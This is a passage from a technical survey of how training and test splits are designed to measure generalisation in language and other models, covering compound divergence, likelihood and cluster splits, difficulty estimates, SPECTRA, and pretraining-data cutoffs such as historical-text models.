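An experimenter who splits reviews by length can assign each one separately, because its length does not depend on the other reviews. Splitting by novelty requires the experimenter to compare whole sets, because whether a phrase is new to a model depends on which other examples are in the training set. Other rules use properties that must be computed with a model, such as the probability that a language model assigns to a text or the share of models that answer a question correctly.

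### Atoms and compounds

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, set out to test whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds, and illustrate the idea with four questions about films:

- **Training:** "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?"
- **Test:** "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?"

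Each verb, name and question pattern occurs once in each set, but in different combinations. The training set combines "who" with directing and "did" with producing, and the test set does the reverse. Nothing about "Who directed Inception?" itself makes it a training question, so the two pairs of questions could be swapped and the test would work equally well.

Keysers and colleagues state two principles for such a split. Every atom in the test set should also occur in training, with frequencies as similar as possible, so that unfamiliar words can't explain a failure. Compound frequencies should differ as much as possible between the training and test sets.

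Keysers and colleagues use data generated by a program so that they can apply these principles exactly. An atom is one of the program's rules. For each example, the program records a graph of the rules it applied and how they depend on each other, and a compound is any part of that graph. Many compounds nearly always occur inside the same larger compound, so counting both would count the same novelty twice. To avoid this, each compound is given a weight. A compound that occurs inside the same larger compound 80% of the time has a weight of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

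### Measuring the difference between two sets

Let p_k be the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient measures how similar the two sets of shares are:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the sets have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with a different value of α for atoms and compounds:

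atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅(training atoms ‖ test atoms)

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁(training compounds ‖ test compounds)

Suppose one compound makes up 1% of the training data and all of the test data, and there is no other overlap. Only one term of the sum is then above zero. With α = 0.5, it is 0.01^0.5 = 0.1, so the divergence is 0.9. With α = 0.1, it is 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.63, so the divergence is only 0.37. The same calculation for other training shares gives:

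| Share of training data | Divergence at α = 0.5 | Divergence at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 0.68 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Keysers and colleagues chose α = 0.1 for compounds because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about whether its frequencies match. A model that has seen a compound in 1% of its training examples has had plenty of chances to learn it, so a test made up of that compound hardly tests novelty. If the compound instead makes up all of the training data and 1% of the test data, 99% of the test compounds are new, and the divergence at α = 0.1 is 0.98. At α = 0.5 the divergence is 0.9 in both cases, which suits atoms, where the aim is to match their frequencies in the two sets.

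### The greedy algorithm

No formula gives the best split directly, so Keysers and colleagues build one step by step:

1. Start with an empty training set and an empty test set, and pick the first example at random.
2. Alternate between adding an example to the training set and adding one to the test set, keeping the desired ratio of sizes.
3. At each step, choose the example that keeps the atom and compound divergences closest to their target values.
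4. At some steps, remove an example instead, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with a mediocre split.

Maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits make compound divergence as high as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. They use only half the data (40% for training and 10% for validation and testing together) because using more would have made high divergence harder to reach.

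Different random choices lead to different splits, so a compound may occur only in the training set in one split, only in the test set in another, and in both in a third. Hupkes and colleagues' equations can still describe the result if τ records the set that the algorithm chose for each example. But this rule covers only the examples the algorithm has processed. A new example belongs to neither set until someone runs the algorithm again, which might also move the old examples.

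### Results on CFQ and SCAN

Keysers and colleagues built a data set for this purpose, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It pairs 239,357 English questions with queries to Freebase, a database of facts, and the model must produce the query from the question. The program that generated CFQ has 443 rules. They also regenerated SCAN, whose grammar has only 38 rules, and recorded which rules produced each command.

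They then measured the divergences of several kinds of split. A pattern split ignores details such as names and keeps all examples with the same structure on the same side of the split.

| Split | CFQ: atoms | CFQ: compounds | SCAN: atoms | SCAN: compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| Output length | 0.033 | 0.176 | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Input length | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.106 | 0.380 |
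| Output pattern | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.221 |
| Input pattern | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 | 0.014–0.020 | 0.734–0.736 |

Measured by compound divergence, the pattern splits of CFQ barely differ from a random split, although no query pattern in the output-pattern test set occurs in training. Even in the MCD splits, the training and test sets share some compounds, since their divergence is below 1, the value for full separation.

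Three neural networks, all trained from scratch, did almost perfectly on random splits and very badly on MCD splits:

| Model | CFQ random | CFQ MCD | SCAN random | SCAN MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues built further splits at intervals of 0.1 in compound divergence and found that accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, compound divergence predicted accuracy with an R² of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.11 to 0.22 for the ratio of training to test lengths. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the researchers deliberately varied compound divergence over its whole range, while length varied only as a by-product.

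Compound divergence doesn't fully explain how hard a split is. The output-length split was harder than its divergence of 0.176 would suggest. The three MCD splits for CFQ have nearly the same divergence, but the models scored between 29% and 37% on the first, so each must have averaged below 15% on the other two. Test queries in the MCD splits are also longer on average than training queries, and the most common error was leaving out part of the query.

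These results are now mainly of historical interest. Fu and Liu also finetuned their pretrained Llama and Qwen models, both small by 2026 standards, on the same three CFQ splits. Llama scored 91.0%, 74.9% and 77.4%, averaging 81.1%, and Qwen averaged 78.7%. Reinforcement learning with partial credit for correct parts and correct structure raised Llama's average to 83.9% and Qwen's to 80.8%.

Reinforcement learning mostly helped the models rank their answers. On the third CFQ split, Fu and Liu's finetuned model answered 77.9% of questions correctly with one attempt, and produced at least one correct answer for 83.3% when they sampled ten. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, the model answered 83.4% correctly with one attempt, and sampling ten answers added almost nothing.

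They also scored the parts of each answer separately. On SCAN's length split, Llama's answers after this training contained 98% of the required actions and matched the correct structure at 92% of positions, but only 23% were entirely right. On the third CFQ split, the corresponding figures were 99%, 90% and 83%. A model can therefore score low on complete answers while getting much of each answer right, especially when the answers are long.

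### Finding atoms in natural data

Questions written by people come with no record of rules to supply the atoms. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes atoms and compounds only from the output, the formal query paired with each question, whose structure is known. In a query about rivers, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The paper calls the resulting splits target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) splits.

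Their algorithm starts from a random split and swaps examples until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then keeps swapping pairs that increase compound divergence without removing any atom from training, and stops when no such pair remains. The condition on atoms is weaker than in CFQ, because an atom that occurs once in training may be common in the test set. The method also does not control how the questions are worded, so a test question may contain an unfamiliar phrase as well as an unfamiliar query.

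Shaw and colleagues found that success on SCAN was a poor predictor of success on human-written questions, and Chaabouni and colleagues later found much the same for translation.

The same method works for other kinds of data if someone has labelled the parts. Yagcioglu, İnce and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, applied it to videos of people cooking, with 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as atoms. The training set might include cutting and celery separately, but never someone cutting celery. They warn that results for pretrained models are hard to interpret, because pretraining may have included the combinations the split holds out.

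Translation data is harder to split because neither the source nor the target sentences have a formal structure. In *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) split Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament speeches, after parsing the English sentences automatically. The atoms are the dictionary forms of words and the grammatical relations between them, and a compound is two words joined by a relation. For example, "Our vigilance is not partisan" contains a compound that links "our" to "vigilance" and another that links "vigilance" to "partisan".

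Most words in natural text are rare, and a word that occurs only once must be in either the training set or the test set, so the atoms in the two sets can never match exactly. Keysers and colleagues avoided this problem by using few rules. Moisio and colleagues left out the 200 most common words and all words with fewer than ten occurrences when calculating divergence, which still left about 8,000 atoms and 400,000 compounds.

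Even with these exclusions, a random split had an atom divergence of 0.13 and a compound divergence of 0.52 with 30,000 test sentences, and 0.28 and 0.60 with 3,000. These divergences come entirely from the limited size of the samples. A compound divergence of 0.5 would be a large shift in CFQ, but a random split of Europarl can produce it by chance. Divergences are therefore comparable only between splits with similar vocabularies and sizes.

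Moisio and colleagues built splits with compound divergences of 0.1 and 1.0, keeping atom divergence at about 0.01 or less, and trained a transformer on each. The scores below measure how much the characters and words in the model's translations overlap with those in a reference translation.

| Translation from English to | Low compound divergence | High compound divergence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
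| German | 54.23 | 50.12 | 0.92 |
| French | 60.11 | 57.13 | 0.95 |
| Greek | 57.05 | 53.77 | 0.94 |
| Finnish | 50.48 | 48.30 | 0.96 |

The drops are consistent but much smaller than those on CFQ. One reason is that a CFQ answer counts only if it is completely right, whereas a translation with one wrong phrase keeps most of its score. Another is that the excluded words still occur in the sentences, so many of the word pairs in a test sentence are familiar from training despite the divergence of 1.0. Moisio and colleagues checked that the harder test sets did not contain longer sentences, but say they have not conclusively shown that the splits measure compositional generalisation.

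### Rare text according to a language model

*Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (Godbole and Jia, 2022) splits data using only a language model, without the theory of how examples are put together that atoms and compounds require. It uses GPT-2 to calculate the log-likelihood of each text, then puts the least likely texts in the test set and the rest in training. Each text has its own log-likelihood, but the threshold depends on the whole data set. If the test set should contain 20% of the data, the threshold is set so that a fifth of the texts fall below it.

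In one version, GPT-2 scores each text after a short prompt describing the task. In the other, Godbole and Jia first finetune GPT-2 on the data. They divide the examples into three parts and score each part with a model finetuned on the other two, so no model scores its own training examples. In this version, a text's score also depends on the texts in the other two parts.

Longer texts tend to have lower likelihoods, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. To remove this effect, Godbole and Jia also made splits that group texts by length and hold out the least likely ones in each group. They compared all these splits on Spider, a collection of questions paired with database queries:

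| Split of Spider | T5-base | GPT-2 medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% | 69.3% | 9.3 |
| Length of question | 50.0% | 39.9% | 10.1 |
| Query template | 60.1% | 51.4% | 8.7 |
| TMCD | 66.2% | 56.2% | 10.0 |
| Likelihood, finetuned | 66.0% | 57.2% | 8.8 |
| Likelihood, finetuned, length controlled | 71.3% | 59.9% | 11.4 |
| Likelihood, prompted | 60.6% | 50.9% | 9.7 |
| Likelihood, prompted, length controlled | 73.5% | 64.5% | 9.0 |

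Length accounts for much of the likelihood split's difficulty on Spider, particularly with the prompted model. On SNLI, a natural language inference corpus, controlling for length made the test slightly harder. ELECTRA-large scored 91.0% on random splits, 82.6% on the likelihood split and 81.6% when length was controlled. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the likelihood split lowered ELECTRA-large's score by only 2.9 points.

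Unlikely texts might have ambiguous or wrong labels. Godbole and Jia checked this on the part of SNLI with several human labels per example, where human accuracy fell from 88.7% on random splits to 83.6% on the likelihood split. This drop of 5.1 points is smaller than ELECTRA-large's 8.4, so poor labels probably explain only part of the model's decline.

They also reversed the split, training on unlikely texts and testing on likely ones. ELECTRA-large then scored 96.7% on SNLI, better than on a random split. Both splits have the same boundary and the same difference in likelihood between training and test texts, so the effect of a shift depends on its direction as well as its size.

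Identifying what makes the rare texts hard is more difficult. The test questions in Spider contain more rare words, more complicated sentences and harder queries. On the prompted likelihood split, 25% of the development queries were rated "extra hard", compared with 16% on a random split. If this mix of ratings were the only cause of the difficulty, T5-base should have scored about 77%, but it scored 65%.

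### Clusters in a model's representations

A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers called its hidden representation. Texts that the network treats alike usually have similar representations. Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023), in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, use these representations to split two collections of social media posts labelled for hate speech. They finetune a model on the task, group its representations into between 3 and 50 clusters, and hold out clusters until the test set contains 10% of the posts. The training and test sets must have the same balance of labels.

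The first algorithm searches for a combination of clusters with the right number of posts for each label, wherever they lie. The second, Closest-Split, starts with the cluster farthest from all the others and adds its neighbours, so the test set comes from a single region.

On Reddit posts, four models including BERT had F1 scores of about 82% for the hate class on random splits, but most scores were between 0 and 25% on Closest-Split. (F1 combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of posts it flags that are hateful.) On the other collection, HateXplain, scores fell by about 36 points, to the level of guessing or below.

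Züfle and colleagues tested whether a training set with a whole region missing is too poor to learn from. Before splitting HateXplain, they set aside another 10% of it at random. Models trained on the Closest-Split training set did about as well on these posts as models trained on a random split, so the Closest-Split models had learned the task for ordinary posts.

It is much less clear what property the split tests. In HateXplain, the performance drop was larger when the training and test sets had fewer words in common (a correlation of −0.51). In the Reddit data, that correlation was absent, and the drop correlated significantly only with the number of hate keyword categories under-represented in training (0.47). Züfle and colleagues conclude that people can't always interpret what makes data difficult for a model.

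In the split plotted for RoBERTa, the held-out posts lie between the model's regions for hateful and harmless posts. Finetuning used the labels to form these regions, so the held-out area may contain many borderline or wrongly labelled posts. A check of human accuracy like Godbole and Jia's would help show whether it does.

Splits based on general-purpose representations usually reduce performance less. In *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026), holding out clusters of ordinary sentence representations lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 13.4 points on five text classification tasks. Züfle and colleagues likewise found that representations from a model not finetuned on the task produced easier splits. *Splytters* also describes a software library with 31 splitting algorithms, one of which can reproduce Closest-Split. Separate tools in the library rank examples, and likelihood splits use one of these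 rankings.

Larson and Shah also found a split that made the training and test sets very different but the task no harder. They divided SST-2, a set of film review sentences, to minimise the similarity between the two sets. A classifier could tell training from test sentences almost perfectly, with a score of 0.995 where 0.5 is guessing, yet sentiment accuracy did not fall. The sentences differed mainly in length, averaging 7.2 words in one set and 15.3 in the other, and the sentiment model handled short and long sentences equally well. Larson and Shah therefore recommend reporting both how different the two sets are and how well the model performs.

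### Difficulty for people and for models

Many studies train models on easy examples and test them on hard ones, usually with human measures of difficulty such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks.

They used item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare exam questions. Each model j has an ability θ_j and each question i a difficulty β_i, and the probability of a correct answer is

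P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together is better than counting wrong answers when different models have answered different questions, because failures by strong models then count for more than failures by weak ones.

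The results agreed poorly with human measures. The highest correlations were 0.56, between difficulty and answer length in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49, between difficulty and the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. But difficulty correlated negatively with the number of steps in MATH (−0.08) and with answer length in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (−0.28). The training set of an "easy to hard" split based on human ratings may therefore contain many questions that are hard for models.

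Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by their difficulty for models, finetuned models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. As the difficulty gap grew, the benefit shrank, and some models ended up worse than before finetuning. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones.

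Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that easy training data worked almost as well as hard data on hard questions, while Pikus and colleagues (2025) found that training on the hardest examples worked best. The measure of difficulty may explain part of the disagreement, as Kordi and colleagues suggest, but the training method may also contribute. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several ways of training models on planning problems. Training on easy problems, which had fewer steps, improved results on harder ones for every method except ordinary supervised finetuning, the method Kordi and colleagues used.

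The groups were also small. For ARC, a set of 1,170 school science questions, each model trained on only 117 examples. Training on ARC brought almost no benefit for any combination of groups, possibly because 117 examples were too few to teach the models anything new at any level of difficulty.

### Splits made by a model like the one tested

If a model helps to choose the test set, its weaknesses may determine which examples are included, which would make comparisons with other models unfair. Godbole and Jia note that this happens in adversarial filtering, which removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model and so penalises that model more than others.

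The last column of their Spider table is a check for the same problem in likelihood splits. GPT-2 medium trails T5-base by 8.8 to 11.4 points on the four splits it was used to make, and by 8.7 to 10.1 points on the others. Only one of the four gaps is outside that second range, so there is little sign of a penalty. This is probably because the scoring model only estimates how common a text is and doesn't answer the question.

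Changing the scoring model had a moderate effect. Likelihoods from finetuned GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large correlated at 0.96, but the resulting test sets differed in 16% of their examples, and T5-base scored 4.2 points lower on the split made with GPT-2 large. Papers that report results on such a split therefore need to specify the scoring model as part of the partition rule.

Züfle and colleagues tested each of their four models on splits made with the others. These splits were also hard, though slightly less so than the split made with the model being tested. One split can therefore be used to compare several models, though it slightly disadvantages the model used to make it. But the four models have similar designs and pretraining data, so the result might not hold for a very different model.

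In Larson and Shah's text experiments, the splits and the classifiers used the same sentence representations. A split that separates those representations may be especially hard for a classifier that relies on them. An experiment on scanned documents avoided this by splitting the data with one model's representations and finetuning two other models. Accuracy still fell by 11.9 to 24.3 points, so a large drop doesn't require shared representations.

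If a difficulty split defines "hard" questions as those most models answer incorrectly, low accuracy on them follows from the definition. Kordi and colleagues found that newer Qwen3 models, which had not contributed to the difficulty scores, also did worse on the harder groups. This supports the ranking of the questions but isn't evidence of a failure to generalise. The change in accuracy after finetuning is informative because it compares the same model on the same questions.

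Difficulty scores can also become outdated, because more capable models could change which questions count as hard, as Kordi and colleagues point out. A split based on the errors of models from 2024 may not separate easy from hard questions for models from 2026, whereas a length split made in 2018 still tests the same property today.

### From similar to dissimilar in steps

A single split shows performance at one distance from the training data. Random splits of biological molecules often put close relatives in both the training and test sets, so researchers have tried many ways to increase that distance. Chemists often use scaffold splits, which keep all molecules with the same core structure in the same set. But Larson and Shah note that molecules with different cores are often still similar. *Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (2025) likewise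 finds that common ways of splitting data on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, including by date and by scaffold, often produce test sets that closely resemble the training data.

*Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines a series of splits. Its method, SPECTRA, needs a definition of when two examples count as similar and a parameter between 0 and 1. At 0, the split resembles a random one. As the parameter rises, SPECTRA removes more of the similar examples, until at 1 no training example is similar to any test example. The experimenter trains and tests a model on each split and plots the results as a curve.

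*Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (2025), which applies SPECTRA to patient records, defines cross-split overlap as the share of training examples that are similar to at least one test example. Each existing benchmark split corresponds to a single point on the curve. Ektefaie and colleagues found 97% overlap in a protein-family split from the TAPE benchmark, equivalent to a parameter of 0.025. A date-based split of PDBBind, a benchmark of protein structures, had 76% overlap, equivalent to a parameter of 0.55.

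This definition measures overlap as the share of training examples that resemble a test example, which can be misleading. Suppose a test set has 100 proteins, one of which resembles 970 of the 1,000 training proteins while the other 99 resemble none. The overlap is 97%, although 99% of the test set is new. It would be useful to also report the share of test examples that resemble a training example.

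Performance generally fell as overlap decreased, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. Ektefaie and colleagues found that no model was best on every task, and that some models could handle unfamiliar sequences on particular tasks. Removing similar examples can also shrink the training set, which may cause part of a decline unless the experimenter keeps the set's size constant.

SPECTRA compares models by a single number, the area under the curve. A model whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 50% has an area of 0.7, and so does a model that scores 70% throughout. The first is more accurate on molecules similar to the training data and the second on dissimilar ones, so choosing between them requires the curves themselves.

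## Splits that include the pretraining data

SPECTRA can remove every training molecule that resembles a test molecule because the experimenter has both sets. Someone who tests a pretrained language model often doesn't have its pretraining data, which may include billions of pages of text, some of them similar to the test examples. A split between finetuning and test data therefore accounts for only part of the model's training data.

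### Three modelling distributions and five loci

Hupkes and colleagues use the term shift locus for the stages between which the data differ. To work out what each locus can evaluate, they write the modelling pipeline as three probability distributions:

Testing: p(Y_tst | X_tst, θ*)

Training: p(θ* | X_tr, Y_tr, φ_tr, θ̂)

Pretraining: p(θ̂ | X_ptr, Y_ptr, φ_pr, θ₀)

Here X and Y are sets of inputs and outputs, θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and φ is settings such as the learning rate. Pretraining starts from initial parameters θ₀ and produces θ̂. Training, or finetuning, turns θ̂ into θ*, which the model uses to assign probabilities to the test outputs. Training and pretraining are distributions because the same procedure can produce different parameters on different runs, for example if the data order changes.

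If a downloaded review classifier fails on long reviews, that is evidence about one set of parameters, θ*. To show that a training procedure produces classifiers with this weakness, an experimenter has to train several of them. The locus determines which of these questions an experiment can address:

| Locus | What it can evaluate | Example with product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | One model, or the training procedure | Train from scratch on short reviews, test on long ones |
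| Finetune train–test | Usually the finetuning procedure | Finetune a pretrained model on short reviews, test on long ones |
| Pretrain–train | The pretraining procedure | Pretrain on news, then finetune and test on a random split of reviews |
| Pretrain–test | One pretrained model, or the pretraining procedure | Pretrain on news, then classify reviews from a prompt alone |
| Multiple | All stages together | Pretrain on news, finetune on short reviews, test on long ones |

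The second and last rows can describe the same training run, but they differ in whether the researchers also study the shift between pretraining and finetuning. If researchers finetune two differently pretrained models on short reviews and compare them on long ones, Hupkes and colleagues count the experiment under multiple loci.

The equations still apply when a pipeline skips a stage, with an empty data set for that stage. In in-context learning, the model receives its task only through the prompt, so the training set is empty and θ* = θ̂. Any worked examples in the prompt count as part of the test input because they don't change the model's parameters.

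None of the five loci can express a difference between the examples in a prompt and the question that follows them, because both are part of a single test input. For example, a prompt might contain five short labelled reviews followed by a question about a long one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a query shift.

Many recent models also go through stages that the three equations don't cover, such as reinforcement learning and mid-training, which continues pretraining on a narrower selection of data. An equation of the same form can describe each extra stage, with the parameters from one stage as the starting point for the next.

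### When nobody can evaluate the pretraining rule

In the formalism, f_pretrain is a definite function, but if a model's corpus is secret, only the developer could say for which values of τ it returns true. An open corpus can also be too large to inspect, so a researcher may know where every document came from without knowing whether any of them resembles the test data.

When a model finetuned on short reviews does well on long ones, a researcher can't tell how much of its performance comes from long reviews in its pretraining data. This uncertainty weakens evidence of successful generalisation more than evidence of failure, because earlier exposure to long reviews would normally have made the test easier.

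Hupkes and colleagues use "assumed shift" for studies that claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data relate to the training data. Sometimes the researchers have no access to the training data, as with the models evaluated on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. In other cases they have the data but publish no extensive analysis, or they consider the shift plausible on general linguistic grounds. Unlike "covariate shift" or "concept shift", the label describes the researchers' evidence rather than the data, so an assumed shift may turn out to be a covariate shift or no shift at all.

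In Hupkes and colleagues' review, assumed shifts are a growing category, and most of them are between pretraining and test data. A study that finetunes a model can at least control the shift between its finetuning and test sets. When researchers test a pretrained model directly, the only possible shift is between the pretraining and test data, and they don't know how the two are related.

### Removing a construction from the corpus

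The most direct solution is to pretrain a model on a corpus that the experimenter has edited. Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021) did this in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem* with negative polarity items, expressions such as "any" and "ever" that are grammatical only in certain environments. For example, the negation in "Bill didn't buy any books" allows "any", which would be ungrammatical in "Bill did buy any books". They studied nine such environments, including negation, conditionals and questions.

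For each environment, they made a version of an English Wikipedia corpus that kept the negative polarity items in that environment. Where they found such an item in one of the other eight environments, they replaced the whole sentence with a neutral one of the same length. They then trained recurrent networks on the full corpus and on each edited version, and tested them on pairs such as "A lady rarely ever…" and "A lady sometimes ever…". A network was right if it gave "ever" a higher probability after "rarely" than after "sometimes".

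In seven of the nine environments, networks trained on the full corpus learned faster and reached higher accuracy. The rarer an environment was in the corpus, the more it tended to benefit from the others (a correlation of 0.76). Hupkes and colleagues correctly cite this study as one whose training data lack certain grammatical environments, but Weber and colleagues tested each network on the environment they had kept in its training data. The experiment therefore measures how much the removed sentences had helped, not how well a network handles an environment absent from its training data.

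In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested language models on a construction they had removed from the training corpus. The construction puts the singular article "a" before an adjective, a number and a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". They found 2,448 instances in BabyLM, a corpus of 100 million words, or about 0.02% of its utterances. After removing these instances, they repeated other sentences to restore the corpus to its original length, then trained small transformers on it from scratch.

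The test used 2,027 sentences in which people had rated the construction clearly acceptable. Each came with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or "beautiful five days", and a model succeeded if it scored the correct version above all four. Models trained on the full corpus succeeded about 70% of the time, and models that had seen no instances of the construction succeeded 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25%, which assumes the four comparisons are independent. Scoring all five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%.

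The result depends on having removed every instance. Misra and Mahowald's search pattern found 17 of the 18 instances in a final hand-checked sample, and the one it missed contained a typo. They also simulated a faulty search by planting 300 instances of a scrambled construction, such as "five beautiful a days", in the training data, and their conclusions did not change.

The models seem to have relied on related phrases that stayed in the corpus. In "a few days is all we need", for example, a plural expression of quantity also behaves like a singular. When Misra and Mahowald removed phrases of this kind as well, the unseen construction became 36.5% less likely on average, and removing a similar amount of other text did not explain the effect. Whether a construction counts as unseen therefore depends on how broadly the experimenter defines τ. The model generalises to a new construction under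 the narrow rule, and removing the related phrases as well shows which evidence it was using.

### Models that stop at a date

A date-based split removes later information on every subject. The model is trained only on text from before a cutoff, and the experimenter asks it about what came later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, surveys earlier projects of this kind. Many were built for forecasting, where a model that had already read about an outcome would seem to predict it. TiMaGPT is a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022, and ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Experimenters can use such a series to move the cutoff a year at a time.

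Older cutoffs are harder to enforce. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from scanned books in Harvard's libraries. A book printed in 1850 can carry a modern ownership stamp, catalogue number or donor's note, so they wrote rules to delete such material, along with web addresses and editors' credits. They acknowledge that some later text may remain.

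Such leaks have also appeared in the output of other models. Luo and colleagues report that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another model, with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly identified who was US president in 1936.

Finetuning can also expose a model to information from after 1913, because developers usually teach it to follow instructions using answers written by people today or by a stronger model trained on modern text. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, forms derived from them, and a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues then finetuned their own historical model on those examples to write questions for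 about 288,000 more answers. A modern model chose which question-answer pairs to keep, so the selection may still reflect some present-day influence.

To check the cutoff, they measured how surprising TypewriterLM and other models found 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise is the negative log-likelihood of an event's description and year, converted to bits and divided by the length in bytes:

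surprise = NLL / (ln 2 × bytes)

The historical models grew more surprised by events after their cutoffs, while a modern comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed comparatively flat.

A rise in surprise after the cutoff doesn't by itself prove that a model was trained on nothing later. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies a similar test to a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, using a history of the Qing dynasty. It divides each model's surprise by that of a modern reference model, then takes the ratio of the result for events after 1840 to the result for events up to 1820. A ratio above 1 means the later events are relatively more surprising. One GPT-2 model had a ratio of 1.09 even though its training collection contained the history used in the test, and three other models of older text had ratios from 1.09 to 1.20. The rise may therefore come partly from training on mostly older text.

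Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding version of the date split, called the "Einstein Test". *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, instead gives a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the target.

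In either version, f_pretrain accepts texts up to the cutoff. The test has a single correct answer that later physics books explain repeatedly, so a leak too small to affect an ordinary benchmark could determine the result. The wording of the question is also a risk, since someone who knows the theory may hint at which assumption to abandon.

A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a strict cutoff limits how much a model can learn. On the easier part of ARC, the set of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43.3% and GPT-1900, a smaller model with a 1900 cutoff, scored 36.7%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model about half the size of TypewriterLM, scored 77.4%. Modern wording and topics in the questions may explain some of the gap. But a model that struggles with school science would probably fail the Einstein Test regardless of what AI in general can do. An informative attempt therefore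 needs a much stronger model with an equally strict cutoff.

### Setting every stage in a synthetic task

An experimenter who generates the data can choose the rule for every stage. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that unknown pretraining data were a major reason.

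They trained models with 100 million parameters on generated arithmetic word problems. A program first draws a graph of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a story about, say, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The property of interest is the number of arithmetic operations in the problem, and each stage has its own range:

| Stage | Operations per problem |
|---|---|
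| Pretraining | 2–10 |
| Reinforcement learning (four alternatives) | 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 |
| Test (three sets) | 2–10, 11–14 and 15–20 |

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the final number and all the steps were right. They measured success on one attempt (pass@1) and whether at least one of 128 attempts succeeded (pass@128). On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, because the models could already solve these problems and only became more consistent. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The pretrained model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, so it received some reward to learn from.

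Zhang and colleagues call the problems with 11 to 14 operations out-of-distribution, which is true relative to pretraining. But for a model that has just been trained on that range, only the specific test examples are new. The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are better evidence of generalisation, because those problems are longer than any in either stage of the model's training.

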